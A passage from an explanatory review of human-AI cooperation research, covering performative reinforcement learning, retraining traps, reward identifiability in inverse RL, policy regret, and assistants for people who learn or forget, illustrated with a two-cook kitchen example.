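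Mandal and colleagues show that the stable policy and the optimal policy can differ even with one state and two actions, a and b. If the agent chooses a with probability x, then a earns ½ − εx and b earns ½ + εx. Action b is better whenever x is above 0, so the only stable policy is to choose b every time, which earns ½ per step. But choosing a with probability ¼ earns ½ + ε/8 on average, or 0.525 when ε = 0.2. At this optimum, the agent would see b earning 0.55 and a earning 0.45, which would give it a reason to always choose b. If it did, the reward for b would drop to 0.5.

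### The retraining trap

The usual way to keep a model up to date is to collect data under the current policy π_t, find the best policy for those data, deploy it and repeat. Each step chooses the π that maximises V(π, π_t). If this process converges, it converges to a stable policy.

With the informed cook, V per round is as follows.

| | She has adapted to an AI on plates | She has adapted to an AI on onions |
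|---|---|---|
| AI does plates | 1 | 0 |
| AI does onions | 0 | 2 |

Retraining compares entries within a column. Suppose the AI starts on plates and the human does onions in every round, so the records show her doing only onions. The designer fits a human model that does onions with probability 1, then calculates that the team earns 1 per round if the AI does plates and 0 if it does onions. The retrained AI therefore does plates, the next shift produces the same records, and the team keeps earning 1 per round when it could earn 2.

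The forecasts "she will do onions" and "she will do plates" both come true once the AI acts on them, so the designer cannot use accuracy to choose between them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at a stable point never contradict the policy that produced them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a medical case in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the clinicians withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death enters the data as a correct prediction.

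Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the effect of a new model into learning, which comes from fitting present conditions better, and steering, which comes from changing them. Moving the AI from plates to onions loses 1 point per round while the cook stays on onions, then gains 2 when she moves to plates. The net gain is 1 point per round, but retraining is based only on the initial loss.

Occasional experiments do not help with the informed cook. If the AI does onions in a random tenth of rounds, she still averages 0.9 per round by doing onions and would average only 0.2 by doing plates. She stays on onions, so every experiment earns 0 and the average falls to 0.9. The designer now has direct evidence that having the AI do onions doesn't work. The switching cook produces the same records as the informed cook as long as the AI always does plates, but after a single experiment she moves to plates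 in the next round. A designer who records the AI's previous job can notice this change.

### When retraining settles

In the informed cook's kitchen, her behaviour switches sharply and there is a stable policy on each side of the switch, so where retraining ends depends on where it starts. A weaker response can remove the trap. Suppose she chooses each job with a probability proportional to e^{βv}, where v is what the job would earn on average and β measures how sharply she responds to differences in v. Plates is the better job for the AI only when she does onions more than two-thirds of the time. With the AI on plates and β = 1, she does onions 73 per cent of the time, so the retrained AI stays on plates. With β = 0.5, she does onions only 62 per cent of the time, so the retrained AI moves to onions. She then does plates 73 per cent of the time, and the team earns about 1.46 per round.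 The trap disappears once β is below about 0.69.

General results have the same form. For predictions, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues (2020) that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < c/β. The constant ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes, c is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β now measures how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/c. If this ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least a thousand.

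For an agent that acts over time, Mandal and colleagues add a penalty to the objective, of strength λ, for concentrating on a few combinations of state and action. The penalty makes the best policy change gradually when the environment does. Retraining converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem if

λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states and ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to the agent's behaviour. This is a demanding condition. With one state, γ = 0.9, fixed transitions and ε_r of only 0.01, λ would have to exceed 2,400, and a penalty that large would swamp the rewards. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, though, and a stable policy exists even without the penalty as long as ε_r and ε_p are finite. What may fail is the process of reaching it.

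Their experiment, inspired by human–AI cooperation, uses a small grid in which a learning agent steers towards a goal while a group of followers can overrule it by majority vote. Ordinary cells carry a penalty of 0.01, some carry 0.02, and dangerous cells carry 0.5. A follower receives a penalty of 0.05 for each intervention. The followers plan with slightly wrong maps of the grid, so they sometimes overrule a good move, like the driver who wrongly grabs the wheel of a self-driving car. After each retraining of the agent, the followers respond to its new policy, and β sets how sharply they respond, as in the cook example.

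With λ at 1, retraining failed to settle when the followers responded very sharply (β = 200). With β at 10, it settled only when λ was large enough, and faster as λ grew. When Mandal and colleagues replaced full retraining with small improvement steps, the policy also settled, but large steps made it diverge. The experiment involved no people and did not measure how much worse the stable policy was than the optimal one. Mandal and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks to zero as the environment's response weakens, so stability is a reasonable target for an AI whose user barely reacts to updates.

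### Reaching the optimal policy

Later work on performative reinforcement learning continued to aim for stable policies until *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy in polynomial time. Unlike retraining, which evaluates new policies in the old policy's environment, this method evaluates each policy in the environment it produces. It makes small random changes to the current policy in opposite directions, evaluates the resulting variants, and uses the differences to estimate which direction improves V(π, π). It then moves part of the way in that direction and repeats.

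The guarantee requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy, that the agent visit every state often enough, and that a penalty on predictable behaviour outweigh the environment's response. The resulting policy is optimal for the objective that includes this penalty. The number of evaluations needed to come within ε of the optimum grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many. In a simulation, the algorithm did better than repeated retraining, whether or not the score included the penalty. The method is probably impractical outside a simulator, because each evaluation with a person would mean deploying a slightly different AI and waiting for the person to adapt to it.

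Its guarantee doesn't cover the informed cook either, because her behaviour jumps at q = 2/3. As q falls from 1 to 2/3, the team's earnings fall from 1 to 2/3 per round. As q falls further to 0, they rise to 2. An algorithm that starts near q = 1 and compares only neighbouring policies would therefore move towards doing more plates. To find the better policy by trial, the designer has to try a very different one, such as a whole shift on onions. That is easy with two jobs but much harder in a task with millions of possible policies.

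## What can be learned about the human from data

A designer may want to use records of a person at work to infer what the person wants, so that the AI can pursue it, and to predict how the person would behave with an untried AI policy. Neither is identifiable from behaviour alone, meaning several answers fit the records equally well. The designer has to add assumptions or collect a different kind of data.

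### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

In the kitchen with two jobs, suppose the AI cannot see the score. It knows that the team earns nothing when both cooks take the same job, x when the human does onions and the AI does plates, and y when they swap jobs, but it does not know that x is 1 and y is 2. If the AI always does plates and the human, who knows the payoffs, always does onions, the AI can conclude that x is not negative. It learns nothing about y, because the human never does plates while the AI does onions.

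Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, restate the condition for a human who works alongside an AI with a known policy. If r lists the reward of each state, it explains the human's policy π exactly when

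(P_π − P_b)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action b.

P_π contains the transition probabilities when she follows π, P_b contains those when she takes action b, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r is the value of each state under π. In every state, her choice must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition because every action is then equally good. Doubling all the rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change whether they satisfy it either, but that ambiguity is harmless because the best policy stays the same.

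A person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who makes none. The cook who chose each job with a probability proportional to e^{βv} was Boltzmann-rational, so she made serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that two kinds of change to the reward are undetectable even with unlimited data from such a person and a known β.

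Potential shaping adds rewards that cancel out over time. Suppose a cook works alone, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. She gets an extra reward of 0.45 when she puts down a first slice of bread, loses 0.5 when she adds something to it, and loses 0.05 for each round she leaves it as it is. A loss of 0.5 one round later counts as 0.45 now, so the changes cancel whatever she does next, and her behaviour cannot show whether she enjoys starting a sandwich.

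Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If an oven works half the time, a cook who gets a reward of 1 whenever she uses it will make the same choices as one who gets 2 when it works and 0 when it fails. But if a repair makes the oven work 90 per cent of the time, the average reward for using it stays at 1 for the first cook and rises to 1.8 for the second. Skalse and colleagues show that when the transition probabilities change, the average reward learned for the affected actions can take any value.

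This matters for cooperation because a new AI policy changes the transitions that the human faces. A reward inferred while the AI handled the plates may therefore be useless for inferring what she wants when it handles the onions. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state, so redistribution is impossible if the designer can rule that out.

The designer could also ask her to compare short stretches of work. Skalse and colleagues find that if her errors follow the Boltzmann pattern, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. Error-free comparisons would reveal less, because they give only a ranking. The frequency of errors also shows how close two options are in reward. But the designer has to know the exact pattern of her errors, and real people are unlikely to follow the Boltzmann pattern perfectly.

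### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a designer who does not know how rational a person is. They describe the person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward and p is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all her biases. Whatever policy the designer observes, every reward is compatible with it, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Without assumptions about the planner, the designer therefore cannot rule out any reward by observing her behaviour.

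For example, this table lists possible explanations, one per row, for the behaviour of a cook who knows the AI's policy and chooses by the Boltzmann rule.

| β | x | y | She does onions when the AI does plates | She does plates when the AI does onions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 73% | 88% |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 73% | 88% |

In the last row she dislikes the finished food and reliably chooses against her own interests. Her behaviour depends only on the products βx and βy, so trying more AI policies would not show which row is true. The AI should prefer onions to plates if one of the first two rows is true, but plates to onions if the last is. In that last case, she would lose an average of 0.73 per round with plates instead of 1.76 with onions.

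Choosing the simplest explanation of a cook's behavior tends not to reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. If a cook always does onions, she may want nothing and act from habit, or she may want to do onions for their own sake. These explanations need little more than a record of her policy, so they tend to be shorter than a realistic account of her goals and biases. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot rule out the perverse cook either.

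For any policy the AI might follow, there is a reward consistent with the data under which the AI's loss is at least half of the worst possible loss. The argument about simplicity is less rigorous because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe those propositions as semi-formal. They also observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. People must therefore share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which behaviour alone cannot supply. Assuming that β is positive would eliminate the last row of the table.

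### What the designer assumes and what the AI needs

In the single-agent formulation, these assumptions go into the human model π_H(a_H | s, θ), in which the designer specifies how the human would act for each possible goal θ. In the multi-agent formulation, the designer assumes that the human follows her part of the best pair of policies. This is a stronger assumption, because she must be rational and also correctly anticipate the AI, but it lets the designer predict how she would respond to an AI policy she has never encountered.

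Fixed models of human error remain standard. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) greatly simplify the fitting but still use a maximum-entropy model of choice, a close relative of the Boltzmann rule. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is very complex, so a designer has to worry about a wrong model of behaviour as well as an ambiguous reward.

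Often the AI can act well without knowing the reward. Skalse and colleagues consider data good enough for a purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. In the kitchen, an AI helping a perfectly rational cook needs to know only which of x and y is larger. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm performs almost as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

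That guarantee suits an AI that takes over the expert's task, but Kleine Büning and colleagues point out that a helper may have to do a completely different job from the human, so matching her performance at her own job is not enough. If the rewards that fit the data recommend different actions, the designer can avoid committing to a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir compute a probability distribution over rewards, and Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, in *Offline Inverse RL*, estimate the whole set of rewards that could explain the demonstrations.

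### Records that fit different humans equally well

Suppose now that the designer knows the payoffs but not whether the human is the onion cook or the informed cook, and that the AI has always done plates. Both cooks would do onions in every round, so the data don't change the probability of either explanation. A designer who initially gives the informed cook a probability of 10 per cent will still give her 10 per cent after 20,000 rounds. Testing whether the human's policy depends on the AI's requires a change in the AI's policy, and these records contain none.

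Random variation in the AI's actions can reveal that a human's behaviour depends on history. Suppose the AI does onions in a random tenth of rounds, and both the onion cook and the switching cook depart from their rules 10 per cent of the time. In the round after the AI does onions, the onion cook does plates with probability 0.1 and the switching cook with probability 0.9. Seeing the human do plates after one such round multiplies the odds that she is the switching cook rather than the onion cook by 9, and seeing it twice multiplies them by 81. The AI does onions about twice in a shift of 20 rounds.

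The AI has to vary its behavior over as many consecutive rounds as the human's choices depend on. If she switches to plates only after the AI has done onions three times in a row, any given run of three rounds has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the switch. The designer would learn much more from a few planned blocks of three rounds than from scattered single rounds.

Random rounds do not identify the informed cook, who knows the mixture and stays on onions unless the AI does onions more than a third of the time. If the AI does onions 30 per cent of the time, the team loses 30 per cent of its earnings and the designer still cannot tell her from the onion cook. To learn how she responds, the designer has to vary the policy she responds to.

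### When a trial is worth its cost

The designer could announce that the AI will handle onions in the next round. If the cook moves to plates, the AI stays on onions for the rest of the shift. If she doesn't, it goes back to plates.

Let p be the probability that she is the informed cook rather than the onion cook, and let N be the number of rounds left, including the trial. Without a trial the team earns N. With a trial it earns 2N if she responds and N − 1 if she does not. The trial is worthwhile on average when

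2Np + (N − 1)(1 − p) > N, or p > 1/(N + 1).

With 20 rounds left, the trial is worth making if p exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent; with one round left, p has to exceed 50 per cent. The threshold is lower when more rounds remain because a failed trial loses one point, while a successful one adds a point in every remaining round. A designer who thinks the two cooks equally likely at the start of a 20-round shift would expect 29.5 points with the trial and 20 without it.

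A failed trial is weaker evidence if she may have missed the announcement. Suppose the informed cook hears each new announcement with probability one half, and once she hears one she knows what the AI is doing. The probability needed to justify a trial then rises to 2/(N + 1). If the odds start even, one failure lowers the probability that she is the informed cook to 1/3, two lower it to 1/5 and three lower it to 1/9. Over a shift of 20 rounds, three attempts are worth making if the earlier ones fail, and a fourth would only break even.

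The trial loses much more reward when the cook adapts slowly. If a responsive cook needs m rounds of the new policy before she changes jobs, the team earns nothing during those rounds, and the trial is worthwhile only when p > m/(N − m). With N = 20, p must exceed 1/3 for m = 5, and no probability is high enough for m = 10. A designer planning only one shift might reasonably choose not to find out whether the cook is responsive, but the same trial could be well worth running over a year.

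### Learning the reward by committing to different policies

In interactive inverse reinforcement learning, an AI learns what a human wants from how she responds to its policies. Kleine Büning and colleagues describe a game in which the AI and the human share a reward that only the human knows. In each episode, the AI commits to a policy, and the human observes it and responds. Once the AI has committed, she faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so by choosing its policy the AI in effect designs the environment in which she demonstrates her preferences.

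In the kitchen example, an AI that does not know x and y could do this by tossing a coin. Suppose it knows that both are positive. If it commits to plates, the human does onions, and if it commits to onions, she does plates. Both responses are consistent with either x > y or y > x. If it commits to choosing at random with even odds, she earns x/2 by doing onions and y/2 by doing plates. She does plates, so y must be larger. The AI could also learn that y is twice x by finding the mixture at which she changes jobs.

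Kleine Büning and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the human responds optimally and the AI's policies can produce any transition probabilities for her. Then there is an AI policy for which her response determines the reward up to scale and an added constant. The AI would need to know the reward already to choose that policy, but it can use the construction to check in a single episode whether a guess is correct. In practice, few assistants have that much control over a person's surroundings.

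Their learning algorithm needs less. After each episode, it uses the human's new response to add a linear constraint like the one above, then picks a reward that satisfies all the constraints so far. It computes the best pair of policies for that reward and commits to the AI's policy from the pair. The average loss per episode goes to zero under three conditions. The human must respond optimally and choose at random between equally good responses. Also, whenever the chosen reward leads to an inferior pair of policies, the human must have an optimal response that exposes the error because it would be suboptimal if that reward were the true one.

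The kitchen violates this last condition. An AI that wrongly believes x > y commits to plates, and the human does onions, as the AI expected. An AI that believes y > x commits to onions and also sees what it expected. The algorithm never tries the coin toss, because an even mixture is not the best policy under either belief. It could therefore keep switching between the two guesses without ever ruling one out. To get the information it needs, an AI sometimes has to commit to a policy that it knows is inferior.

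Kleine Büning and colleagues used simulated humans to compare an interactive AI with one that saw responses only to its first policy. In a maze of 49 cells, the human moved a cart towards three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3, while the AI, which did not know where the rewards were, could unlock two doors at a time. Other tests used random problems with 200 states. With optimal humans, the interactive AI did much better after a few episodes. With Boltzmann-rational humans whose β the AI did not know, extra data from the same environment helped somewhat, but data from new environments helped far more.

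Armstrong and Mindermann, by contrast, found that more environments do not help. The results differ because Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the human's responses are optimal or follow a Boltzmann model with β of at least zero, while Armstrong and Mindermann assume neither.

### Partners who respond to the history of policies

An AI that learns over many episodes needs a way to measure how much reward it loses through its choices. The usual one, external regret, compares the AI's total reward with what the best fixed policy would have received given the partner's actual behaviour. If the AI does plates for 20 rounds and the informed cook does onions throughout, the external regret is zero, because the AI would have received no reward for doing onions as well.

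Policy regret instead asks what the partner would have done if the AI had followed the other policy from the start. For T episodes it is

PR(T) = max over π of Σ_t [V(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − V(π_t, f_t(π_1, …, π_t))],

where f_t gives the partner's policy in episode t as a function of all the AI's policies so far, and V is the reward earned in one episode. If each round counts as an episode, an AI that stays on plates has a policy regret of 40 − 20 = 20 with the informed cook and 38 − 20 = 18 with the switching cook.

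*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) establishes how small any learner can keep this regret. If the partner's memory is unlimited, then for every learner there is some partner and some game in which the regret grows in proportion to T. For example, a cook might decide after her first shift with the AI whether she will ever do plates, and never reconsider. The AI has only that one shift to win her over, and it cannot know in advance how to do so.

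If the human's rule can change arbitrarily between episodes, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with episode length in the worst case, even if her memory is limited. With limited memory and a fixed rule, the regret can still keep growing until the AI has tried a number of policies comparable to the total available. In a shift of 20 rounds, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to schedule the AI's jobs in advance. If her responses follow no pattern, the AI learns nothing about her response to one schedule by trying another.

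Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add an assumption called consistency: if two AI policies prescribe the same behaviour in a given state at a given step, the partner must behave the same way there under both. The AI can then reuse what it learns, and they give algorithms whose regret grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode roughly halves each time T quadruples.

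They argue that consistency is natural for a partner who pursues her own interests. The informed cook satisfies it as long as she chooses a job separately in each round. But a perfectly rational partner can violate it if her choices have lasting effects, so consistency excludes some of the people who plan furthest ahead. The cook who had to pick one job for the whole shift violated it because her choice in round 1 depended on what the AI would do later.

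These worst-case results allow for hostile partners, so they do not show that cooperation with a person is hopeless. A designer who knows the payoffs and trusts the cook to respond optimally can calculate the cook's response to each of the million schedules without trying any. If the cook instead ignores the AI's policies and never changes her own, the AI only has to learn an ordinary MDP. The hard cases are those in which she responds to the AI but the designer does not know how.

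### When the human sees more than the AI

Records can mislead even when they include several AI policies. Suppose a manager puts the AI on onions only on busy nights, and the cook chooses her task by the number of customers, doing plates on busy nights and onions on quiet ones. If the records omit the number of customers, she appears to respond to the AI. A designer who then put the AI on onions every night would find both of them doing onions on quiet nights. The number of customers is a confounder, a common cause of the AI's policy and the cook's behavior. Assigning the AI's policy at random each night would keep it from depending on the number of customers.

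Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*, study a physician who, at each visit, measures a patient's corticosteroid level and decides whether to give a drug. She also considers the patient's mood and wealth, which the hospital's database omits. In the simulation, her rule always picks the worse treatment.

In their table of outcomes, when the corticosteroid level is low and all combinations of mood and wealth are equally likely, the patient ends up healthy 25 per cent of the time under her choices. Giving the drug to everyone or to no one raises this to 55 per cent. Doing the opposite of what she intends raises it to 85 per cent, because her intention reveals the mood and wealth that the computer cannot see. Her choices follow an exact rule, but they seem random to someone who sees only the corticosteroid level, and fitting the Boltzmann model to them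 would give β = 0.

The computer can learn this by recording the treatment she intends, sometimes replacing it with a random one, and recording the result. In Zhang and Bareinboim's example, adding her intention to the state produces an MDP in which the computer is the only agent. The computer that used her intention earned a total reward of 20,211, against 13,076 for one that simply replaced her. When the computers had to learn by trial instead of starting with a full model, the totals were 20,335 and 13,278. Reusing data on her unaltered decisions raised the 20,335 to 20,574.

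Zhang and Bareinboim also prove that if the human sees no more than the computer does, her choices add nothing, so the computer could replace her without loss. An assistance game does not meet that condition, because the human knows θ and the AI does not.

The simulation also holds the physician's rule fixed while the computer overrides her. A real physician might notice that the computer always gives the opposite of what she asks for, and start asking for the treatment she does not want. The computer would then reverse her request and give the worse treatment every time.

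## Humans who learn while they work with the AI

People who work with an AI for a long time usually learn what it tends to do, how the task works, or what they themselves want. For example, a physician might notice that a computer reverses her requests and change what she asks for. If the designer knows the rule by which a person learns, what the person has learned so far is part of the state, usually a hidden part, and the AI still faces a POMDP. If the designer doesn't know the rule, or if the AI and the person each revise their policies in response to the other, the transition probabilities the AI faces keep changing, and the guarantees of single-agent learning no longer hold.

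Suppose the cook in the two-job kitchen keeps a tally of the AI's jobs. She starts on onions and does plates once the AI has done onions in more than a third of the rounds so far. If the AI does plates for ten rounds and then moves to onions, she collides with it six times before she changes jobs, so the move raises the total only if more than 12 rounds remain. After 20 rounds on plates, the move would cause 11 collisions and raise the total only if more than 22 rounds remained. Her way of learning stays the same even as her behaviour changes, so the designer can add the tally to the state and plan as for the switching cook. If she brings a tally from her work with an earlier AI, the new AI cannot see it and has to infer it from what she does.

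### A person who is discovering what she wants

In an assistance game, the human knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In its example, a robot helps a person tidy her desk while she tries out different ways to arrange it. A robot that infers a settled preference from her current arrangement will be wrong, because she is still experimenting.

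A multi-armed bandit is a choice among several options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. In each round of the assistive version, the human asks for an arm, based on the arms and rewards she has seen so far. The robot sees her request and pulls that arm or another. She then sees which arm it pulled and the reward. The robot never sees a reward, so it learns about the arms only from her requests. For any fixed human learning rule, finding the robot's best policy means solving a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the arms' true averages and the human's internal state.

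Helping someone who already knows what she wants is easy in theory. If she asks for the best arm more often than any other, the robot can pull the arm she requests most, and its expected total loss stays finite however long the task lasts. If she is still learning what she likes, the same robot can keep choosing the wrong arm forever. Suppose she knows that tomato soup satisfies her half the time, and she has never tried a new soup that would satisfy her 60 per cent of the time. She tries the new soup once, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it disappoints her. If it does, and she always asks for the soup with the best record, she goes back to tomato soup for good, and the robot infers from her repeated requests that she prefers it. A robot that modelled her as a learner would serve the new soup several more times before relying on her requests. Chan and colleagues prove that if such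 a robot keeps trying every arm, but less and less often, its average loss per round approaches zero for any human who most often asks for the arm with the best record.

They tested the idea with simulated humans in a 50-round task with four arms, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0. They trained a neural network as the assistant for each learning rule. They also trained one for a human who knows the best arm and asks for it, apart from occasional random errors. They then paired this assistant with the learners. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

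| Simulated human | Assistant trained on her actual rule | Assistant that assumes she already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: asks for the arm with the best record, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: repeats an arm that paid, otherwise changes at random | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: asks for each arm as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
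| Upper credible limit: favours arms that might turn out well, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index: close to optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five rules, an assistant that ignored the learning was worse than no assistant. Even with the right assistant, the near-optimal learner did slightly worse than she would have alone. Chan and colleagues attribute this to approximate training, since a perfect assistant could have copied her requests. The exception to the first result was the upper credible limit rule, the one that researchers had proposed as a model of how people behave in bandit tasks. Ignoring the learning can therefore harm some learners, but the experiment does not show that the harm is large for people.

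The person who learns best alone is not always the easiest to help. Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor strategy for someone on her own, because she keeps leaving good arms after a single bad result. But the robot can infer the last reward from her next request, since she asks for the same arm after a 1 and a different arm after a 0. It can then run the best available bandit strategy as if it saw the rewards itself. With the robot's help, she fell short of the best arm by a total of 3.5 over the 50 rounds, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. Across all the rules and their variants, the assisted loss tended to be smaller when the first five requests revealed more about the best arm (correlation −0.82).

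An assistant designed for a person who learns can still do harm if the designer assumes the wrong learning rule. The assistant trained on the greedy learner helped all the learners except the near-optimal one. But the greedy learner did worse with every assistant trained on another rule, and the assistant trained on the near-optimal learner harmed all but one of the five learners. Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers need to find out how people actually learn in such settings.

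### How readily a person follows a robot

A person can also adapt by dropping her own plan and following the robot's. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The job goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor can then see the way. An inexperienced partner may start to turn the table the other way, and the table does not move while the two push in opposite directions.

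In the bounded-memory adaptation model, the person follows one of a few strategies, called modes, and remembers only the last k steps. When her mode differs from the robot's, she switches to the robot's mode with probability α, called her adaptability, and otherwise keeps her own. She never switches if α = 0 and switches after one step if α = 1.

The robot does not know α, so it treats α as a hidden variable and updates its belief every time the two disagree. If it starts with equal probabilities for α of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and she insists on her own way once, the probability that she will never adapt rises from 0.2 to 0.4. After a second refusal it is 0.53. By insisting, the robot may therefore get her to adapt, and it also learns how likely she is to do so. Its policy depends on its belief about α. In simulation, the same policy made the robot give in after two steps with a partner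 whose α was 0, and lead a partner with α = 0.75 to the better strategy after several steps.

In the first study, *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016), 69 people carried a simulated table online, with video playback. Participants were more likely to adapt to the robot that used this model than to one that had learned their preferences by swapping roles with them (p = 0.036). They also found it more trustworthy than a robot that always insisted on the best strategy (p = 0.048).

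In a second study, *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table with a real robot arm. Each participant said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice. The joystick did not move the arm directly, so a robot rewarded only for the task would have ignored it. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for disagreement. The better bottle was worth 11 and the other 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted up to 0.32, so it was worthwhile for the robot to insist for about three steps. Since joystick movements are noisy, the robot had to infer the person's current goal as well as α.

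Participants did the task three times, with one of three robots:

- With the robot that inferred α, 9 of 16 people took the better bottle in the last trial, and 12 of 16 did so at least once.
- With a robot that always followed the person's preference, 2 of 17 changed bottles.
- The third robot always went for the better bottle, whatever the person did.

Trust in the robot that inferred α averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in the robot that always insisted and not significantly different from trust in the robot that always complied. With 16 or 17 people in a group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. The comparison with the insistent robot has another weakness, because the researchers told only the other two groups in advance that the robot had a mind of its own and might not follow their inputs. This may have softened their judgement of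 a robot that disobeyed. The warning is a less likely explanation for the difference in behaviour, since both groups that heard it used the same arm and more than a few people changed bottles in only one of them.

The model assumes that α stays fixed during the task. Nikolaidis and colleagues ran two further experiments relevant to this assumption. In one (n = 58), people who had refused to adapt with the table were also less likely to adapt when they had to pass a robot in a corridor, so adaptability is at least partly a trait that carries over between tasks. In the other (n = 43), the researchers expected stubborn participants to trust the robot more over repeated trials and to become more adaptable as a result, but the results did not support this.

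### People who forget

A person may also act on false beliefs because her memory is poor. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user who chooses well given what she remembers but remembers imperfectly. The paper gives the example of someone who looks for a phone in several unlikely places because she has forgotten where she last used it. Her search looks irrational to an observer who has a perfect record of what happened.

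The model separates the true history from the user's memory of it, in which past observations can change or vanish. The user forms her belief from this corrupted memory, then takes the actions that look best under that belief. The assistant cannot observe what she currently remembers or how fast she forgets.

The test task is a small maze in the shape of a T. An object in a side room, such as a ball, shows which arm of the T contains the reward. At every step, the user loses each stored sighting of the object with a fixed probability d. With d = 0.4, a sighting survives three steps only 22 per cent of the time. If she has three sightings, the chance that at least one survives three steps is 52 per cent. In simulations, a user with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the correct arm. With d = 0.4 she stayed to collect more sightings, and with d = 0.7 she went back to check again.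 With d = 1 she skipped the side room and guessed.

These differences let an observer estimate d. Zhu and colleagues keep a set of candidate values, simulate several possible memories for each, and give more weight to the values that best predict the user's next move. The average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the method took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because the two lead to similar behaviour.

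They then added an assistant that was given the reward's location. It could do nothing, take a small penalty to remind the user of something she had seen, or take a larger penalty to tell her what to do. It learned to leave users with d up to 0.3 mostly alone and to give reminders to those with intermediate values of d. When d was 0.9 or more, it relied on instructions because the user would forget a reminder almost at once. An assistant that treated all mistakes as random noise would have no reason to prefer a reminder to an instruction.

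The experiments involved no people, and the simulated users matched the assistant's assumptions very closely. The assistant knew the maze and the form of the memory process, and had to infer only d and the current memories. It also assumed that users always believe a reminder and accept an instruction only when they are unsure. The inference works because the designer has already specified how the simulated user turns beliefs and goals into actions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest. With a real user, the assistant could mistake an error caused by inattention or a different goal for forgetting.

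### When both sides learn at once

In all of these models the human changes, but the designer can write down how. Suppose instead that the AI has no such model and assumes the cook will repeat her last job. It then takes the job she did not do in the previous round, which is the same rule the switching cook follows. If both start on onions, both move to plates in round 2 and back to onions in round 3, and they keep switching together, so the team earns nothing for the whole shift. Either of them would have lost at most one round with a partner who stuck to one job.

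*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem that another learning agent creates for standard methods such as Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each state and moves the estimate a little towards each new result. The proof that these estimates become correct requires the environment's probabilities to stay the same. When another agent is learning too, its policy changes after the AI collects its data, and the action values that the AI is estimating change with it.

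Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. If the AI in the kitchen keeps its last job half the time after a collision, the pair settles after two collisions on average and has a two-in-three chance of settling on the split that earns 2. But the theory of MDPs does not guarantee such an outcome, so a designer has to establish it separately for each pair of learning rules. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the existing methods by how much the AI assumes about the other agent. In the simplest methods, the AI ignores its partner's learning, and in others it discards old data to keep up. In more elaborate ones, it prepares responses to particular kinds of partner, learns a model of the partner, or reasons about what the partner expects of it.

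### Anticipating the partner's next lesson

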